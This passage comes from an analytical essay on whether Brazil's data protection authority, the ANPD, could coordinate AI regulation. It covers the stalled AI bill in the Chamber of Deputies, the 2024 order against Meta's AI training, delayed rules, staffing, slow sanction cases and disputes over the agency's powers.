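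She suggests that the ANPD encourage the creation of new sector authorities and that the law count approved self-regulatory bodies as specific regulators. Both would reduce the ANPD's workload, but new authorities would take years to build, and self-regulators would need supervision. An industry could also set up a weak self-regulator to avoid the ANPD. Palma's condition that the ANPD authorise and inspect these bodies is therefore essential, although it would reduce the amount of work saved.

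She is less concerned about public services, because she thinks a senior official or ministry always acts as the regulator in practice. This is the least convincing part of her analysis, because a ministry that used AI to decide who receives a benefit would be supervising itself. The executive added "social" activities to the ANPD's residual competence, which might help in some of these cases, but only if courts did not treat the ministry as the sector's regulator.

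### The bill in the Chamber

The Chamber of Deputies must choose a version of the SIA or write its own. A special committee is due to consider the report by the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, before it goes to the full Chamber. In early June 2026 the Speaker, Hugo Motta, wanted the committee to vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). He said freedom could be combined with "a type of accountability".

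The plan failed almost at once. On 9 June Hugo Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still drafting (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). He also wanted an agreement with the Senate before going ahead (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). An agreement mattered because the Senate decides whether to accept the Chamber's changes to a bill that began in the Senate. Without one, senators could restore their own version of the SIA.

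By July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

After Lula's re-election, JOTA's *O que esperar do governo Lula na Pauta Digital* (2026) predicted in early November that AI regulation would return to the executive's agenda in his next term, and listed passing an AI law among the challenges. On 19 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) reported that the government was prioritizing the bill for the end of 2026.

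The Chamber has little time left to vote before its recess, which is due to start on 23 December. On 2 December Hugo Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities. The same day the Chamber approved urgent treatment for 16 bills, which lets them skip the committees and go straight to the full Chamber (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). That procedure could speed up the AI bill, but it would not produce the agreement with the Senate that Motta said he needed.

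The Chamber has still not voted. If it doesn't vote before the new deputies take office on 1 February 2027, both bills will carry over, because the Chamber's rules exempt proposals from the Senate and the executive from the shelving that normally follows the end of a legislature. The special committee will cease to exist, so the new Chamber may need to appoint another rapporteur. Any agreement on the ANPD's role would then have to satisfy the incoming Senate, with its right-wing majority, rather than the one that gave the agency the job in 2024.

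## What the ANPD's record shows about its capacity

The ANPD could act against AI companies without an AI law because the LGPD covers the personal data that goes into their models. In its best-known AI decision, in July 2024, it stopped Meta from training on Brazilians' data. The case is good evidence that the agency could move quickly. But its regulations and sanctions took far longer, and for most of Ortunho's term it had very few staff.

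### The Meta case

On 26 June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on its users' public posts, including photos, videos and audio. The ANPD opened an inspection on its own initiative. On 2 July it ordered Meta to stop or be fined R$50,000 (about US$9,000) a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Faces Suspension of AI Data Training in Brazil*.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* draws on the ANPD's decisions to set out the board's four objections. The main one was that Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets an organisation use data without consent if it respects people's reasonable expectations. Posts can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexuality, and the LGPD does not accept that ground for such sensitive data. Even for other data, the board doubted that people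 who had shared pictures with friends years earlier could have expected them to be used to train an AI model.

The board also found that Meta had told European users about the change by email and in its apps, while Brazilians had to find it in the company's privacy centre. Opting out took Brazilians eight steps. Meta had not explained how training on children's and adolescents' data served their best interests, as the LGPD requires.

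Ortunho chaired the board. Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024), which praises the decision, cites the order as 20/2024/PR/ANPD, a number that suggests his office issued it. But the legal reasoning was Miriam Wimmer's, so the case is better evidence of the agency's abilities than of his own.

Meta called the order a "setback for innovation", according to BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil*. It asked the board to lift the suspension or at least give it more time to prove compliance. On 10 July the board refused to lift the suspension because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates or evidence, but it gave Meta five more working days to prove compliance.

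Meta then submitted a compliance plan, and on 30 August the board let it resume training on adults' data. The company agreed to notify users at least 30 days before the new processing began, simplify the opt-out form and open it to people without accounts. It also promised to replace identifying details with pseudonyms before training and to guard against attempts to re-identify people. The ban on using minors' data stayed in place. Reuters' *Brazil* (2024) reported that Meta began sending the notices on 3 September.

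This was a success for a small agency, which acted within a week and won changes from one of the world's largest companies in two months. The daily fine is very unlikely to have persuaded Meta, since two months of it would have cost about R$3 million. The suspension itself and the prospect of heavier sanctions probably mattered more.

The success had limits. The notices that Meta agreed to send Brazilians resembled those it had already sent Europeans. The board also left the hardest question, whether legitimate interest can justify training AI on personal data at all, to the main inspection. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it was unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' data before the order, and what would happen to that data if it had. Lobato (2026) reports in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* that the ANPD still had proceedings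 under way in September 2026 on the use of personal data to train generative AI.

The Meta order was also based entirely on data protection law. The board examined the company's notices, forms and legal grounds, and did not need to test a model. Other cases are more relevant to the AI role, though they still concern personal data. In a 2026 technical note on Grok, xAI's chatbot, the ANPD recorded that its inspectors had repeatedly tested the platform before complaints about it arrived. The agency also carried out 27 inspection activities on facial recognition in 2024 and 2025.

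### Unfinished rules on AI

Ortunho told senators in October 2023 that the ANPD took six to twelve months to write a regulation, according to the Senado Federal transcript. The one on AI has taken much longer. Staff opened the project in May 2024 and consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, as the ANPD's *Nota Técnica 12* (2026) records. They were still writing the draft on 30 June 2026, according to *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026). It still had to go through internal consultation, impact analysis, public consultation on the text, legal review and a board vote.

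The delay weakens Ortunho's argument that the ANPD was already regulating AI through Article 20. The project's main purpose is to explain how that article applies to AI, and until it is finished, banks and recruiters have to work out much of this themselves. A separate regulation on individuals' rights, which also covers Article 20, was further along but still waiting for the board to approve a public consultation.

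Most of the ANPD's other rules were late too. By October 2026 it had finished only two of the 19 projects on its 2025–2026 agenda, with 16 in progress and one not begun, according to Queiroz's account of the agency's sixth-anniversary report. The ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) shows that the agency had planned to publish two items from the agenda in 2025 and published none.

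Two out of 19 is a somewhat harsh measure of the ANPD's progress, because the agency added three of the projects in December 2025, after Congress passed a law on children's online safety, and had never planned to start three others before the second half of 2026. But a staff shortage does not explain all of the delay. At the end of June 2026, finished guides on high-risk data processing, religious organisations and anonymisation were waiting for approval by the board, which Ortunho chaired and which had been one director short since November 2025.

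The agency worked faster on its child-safety projects. In about five months, staff consulted the public and produced an impact analysis and a draft guide on who the new law covers, even though the original agenda gave precedence to older projects, including the one on AI. A guide is easier to write than a binding regulation, and companies needed to know quickly what the new law required. Still, the ANPD left its AI project waiting while it did more urgent work, and that could happen again if it coordinated the SIA alongside its other duties.

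### The sandbox and the AI centre

The ANPD has also tried to learn about AI by working with companies. In 2024 its board approved a call for participants in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. Wimmer (2024) wrote the opinion on the call, *Voto nº 28/2024/DIR-MW/CD*. The ANPD is using the pilot to test ways to make automated decisions transparent and explainable, again with Article 20 in mind. The three participating companies work in medical diagnosis, transport and security for the financial sector.

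By September 2026 the tests were in their final phase, and the ANPD expected to publish the full results by the end of October, Lobato reported. The sandbox is useful to the agency because the staff who write the AI rules can see what kind of explanation a company is able to give. But three companies are a small sample. Under the SIA, Anvisa and the Central Bank would have most of the responsibility for health and finance, so the pilot offers little practice with businesses that have no regulator of their own. The ANPD plans a second sandbox for 2027, but on technology for protecting children online.

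The AI centre is newer. Lucas Anjos, the ANPD's superintendent of technological innovation and a co-author of its 2023 study of the AI bill, said at a seminar shortly before Lobato's article appeared that the centre would provide computing infrastructure and trained specialists. He said this would let the agency analyse AI systems whether or not Congress passed an AI law. His department had grown from 17 people in April to 43. Critics say a data protection regulator lacks this kind of expertise, but the agency was still setting the centre up in September, so the centre is evidence of the agency's intentions more than of its ability.

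The ANPD publishes its own studies of new technologies in *Radar Tecnológico*, which has recently covered deepfakes. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos*, reports that the ANPD also hired five outside consultants for studies, through the United Nations Development Programme, at about R$83,000 each. One of the studies is about AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Candidates needed a doctorate in any subject and at least two years' work in data protection or children's online safety. Queiroz questions why the ANPD excluded experienced specialists without doctorates. The requirements he lists also did not include any experience with AI, which is at least as odd for the study of AI agents.

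### Staff

The ANPD started in 2020 with 36 posts and no employees of its own. When Ortunho called it the natural authority for AI in October 2023, it had 119 people, all on secondment from other public bodies. He told senators that the British regulator had more than 900 for a population of about 70 million. At the ANPD, four people monitored compliance for all of Brazil, three or four handled sanctions, and another four dealt with security incidents. The ANPD had received 730 incident reports and 2,647 petitions and complaints.

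Ortunho could choose seconded staff who suited the work, but he could not offer them senior posts or a career, and other agencies kept hiring them away after the ANPD had trained them. At the time of the hearing, he was losing one of his inspection coordinators and his communications adviser.

By October 2026 the workforce had grown to 412, according to the six-year report, though Lobato gives about 500, a figure from the September seminar. This large increase partly answers the objection that the ANPD was too small. But 188 of the 412 were still on secondment and 171 were temporary. The government had created 200 permanent posts for data protection specialists, but the agency had yet to fill them. Temporary staff can stay for at most five years, so many could leave just as the ANPD gained experience with a new AI law.

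Ortunho argued that any agency would need more resources to regulate AI. The 2025 annual report suggests that the ANPD also had trouble using the resources it already had. It completed about 35% of the purchases it had planned for the year, against a target of 80%. The ANPD notes that many of the others were well advanced by December.

### Guidance before punishment

In six years the ANPD opened 36 sanction cases and finished eight, according to the anniversary report cited by Queiroz. The other 28 were still open in October 2026.

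Many of the 36 cases were new, so the eight completions look worse than they are. Palhares (2026), in *O novo normal da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, counted 24 cases that the agency had begun by the end of July, apparently all in 2026. If the eight finished cases came from the other 12, the ANPD had completed two-thirds of its older ones. The number eight is also slightly uncertain. The annual report lists nine first-instance decisions, three in 2023 and six in 2024, and the anniversary report may have left out cases still under appeal.

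The time the cases took is more worrying. Decisions took an average of 474 days in 2023 and 609 days in 2024, compared with the agency's baseline of 288. The 2024 average is high partly because staff were clearing a backlog of old cases, but in 2025 they finished no cases. An AI company can replace its model several times in 609 days, so the ANPD would probably have to rely on emergency orders like the one against Meta.

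Ortunho defended the ANPD's approach by arguing that punishment should come last. He told senators in 2023 that fines do not always work, and that some companies owed their regulator more than they were worth. The ANPD would keep talking to a company as long as it was honest and willing to comply. This approach makes sense for an agency with four people to monitor a whole country, and for a law that many organisations barely understood. But the case for it needs evidence that organisations change their behaviour as a result.

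In one campaign, the ANPD checked whether 56 companies and public bodies had appointed a data protection officer and given people a way to contact them. Of these, 27 complied fully and eight received notices to correct problems. The remaining 21, more than a third, did not answer the agency, which opened sanction cases against them. Guidance therefore worked for about half of the group, on a simple requirement. These 21 cases also make up most of the ANPD's 36 sanction cases, so it has brought few about anything as complicated as an AI system.

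The ANPD's dealings with Meta also give reason for caution. In 2021 it recommended changes to Meta's privacy policy, in the inquiry that Ortunho later described to senators as a success. In 2024 the board cited that recommendation when it found the company's opt-out inadequate.

The ANPD became much tougher in 2026. The law firm TozziniFreire counted only one fine by the agency up to mid-2025, for R$14,400. In August 2026 the ANPD fined TikTok's Brazilian company R$153.7 million, more than 10,000 times as much. "Our work is technical", Ortunho said of the fine, as quoted in *‘Nosso trabalho é técnico’, diz presidente da ANPD sobre multa milionária* (Panho, 2026). Panho attributes the fine to the child-safety law, but the ANPD's *Relatório de Instrução* (2026) bases it on five breaches of the LGPD, with a separate fine for each. The case shows that the ANPD can prepare a large and detailed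 decision against a major platform. In October it was still checking whether the company had complied.

### Independence and "superpowers"

Ortunho spent much of his term trying to make the ANPD more independent. In March, seven months before his Senate testimony, he told the Supreme Court that Brazil could not improve its regulation of online platforms without strengthening the agency (Ortunho, 2023). The main changes in its status and duties are listed below. A provisional measure is a presidential order that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into law.

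| Date | Legal instrument | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2018 | Provisional Measure 869, later Law 13,853 of 2019 | Created the ANPD within the Presidency |
| 13 June 2022 | Provisional Measure 1,124, later Law 14,460 of 25 October 2022 | Made it a special autarchy, a legal entity separate from the Presidency |
| 23 January 2023 | Decree 11,401 | Linked it to the Ministry of Justice |
| 17 September 2025 | Law 15,211 and Decree 12,622 | Gave it responsibility for protecting children online |
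| 17 September 2025 | Provisional Measure 1,317, later Law 15,352 of 25 February 2026 | Made it a regulatory agency |
| 20 May 2026 | Decrees 12,975 and 12,976 | Gave it new powers to regulate, inspect and punish |

From the start, nobody outside the ANPD had to approve its decisions, but the Presidency provided its budget and offices. *A proteção de dados pessoais sob o olhar do “Grande Irmão”* (Andrade, Rebouças and Andrade, 2023) discusses the risk that politicians would interfere in the agency's work. The 2022 change gave the ANPD formal administrative autonomy, but it still depended on the Presidency, and later on the Ministry of Justice, for practical support. Ortunho told the senators in 2023 that he could not even obtain an internal auditor, and that regulatory agencies had forms of independence that the ANPD still lacked.

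It became one two years later, on the day President Lula signed the child-safety law. The timing suggests that the government strengthened the ANPD because it needed a regulator for that law. This partly supports Ortunho's view that capacity can follow new duties. But the duties came first, and the permanent posts that came with them were still empty more than a year later. An AI law could easily produce the same delay between new duties and the staff to carry them out.

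The ANPD used its independence against the government at least once, when it issued warnings to the Ministry of Health. A warning is the mildest sanction, although the law does not allow the agency to fine a ministry.

In 2026 critics began to complain that the ANPD had too much power. On 12 August it suspended live broadcasts on Discord, a chat platform. Experts agreed that it had the authority to supervise Discord but thought the order was open to challenge (Moraes, 2026, *ANPD tem poder para fiscalizar Discord, mas competências ainda são discutíveis*). The agency then announced that it would check whether other platforms and AI tools followed the rules under Brazil's internet law (Panho, 2026, *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT*).

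In the September interview that Motta reported, Ortunho blamed the censorship charge on opponents of the agency's inspections. He may well have been right about some of the critics' motives, but the experts doubted the legal basis of an order, which does not depend on motives. Some of the ANPD's new powers also come from presidential decrees, which a later president could revoke. If the agency regulated AI, companies would challenge the limits of its authority in court, so it would need to cite a specific power in the law for each order.

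A week after Ortunho's interview, technology companies feared the reverse, that a new Ministry of Justice initiative would take work away from the ANPD and leave different parts of the government competing to write the rules for platforms, according to *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* (Machado da Costa, 2026). The ANPD is still linked to that ministry. Becoming a regulatory agency protected its decisions but did not stop the government from giving similar work to another body.
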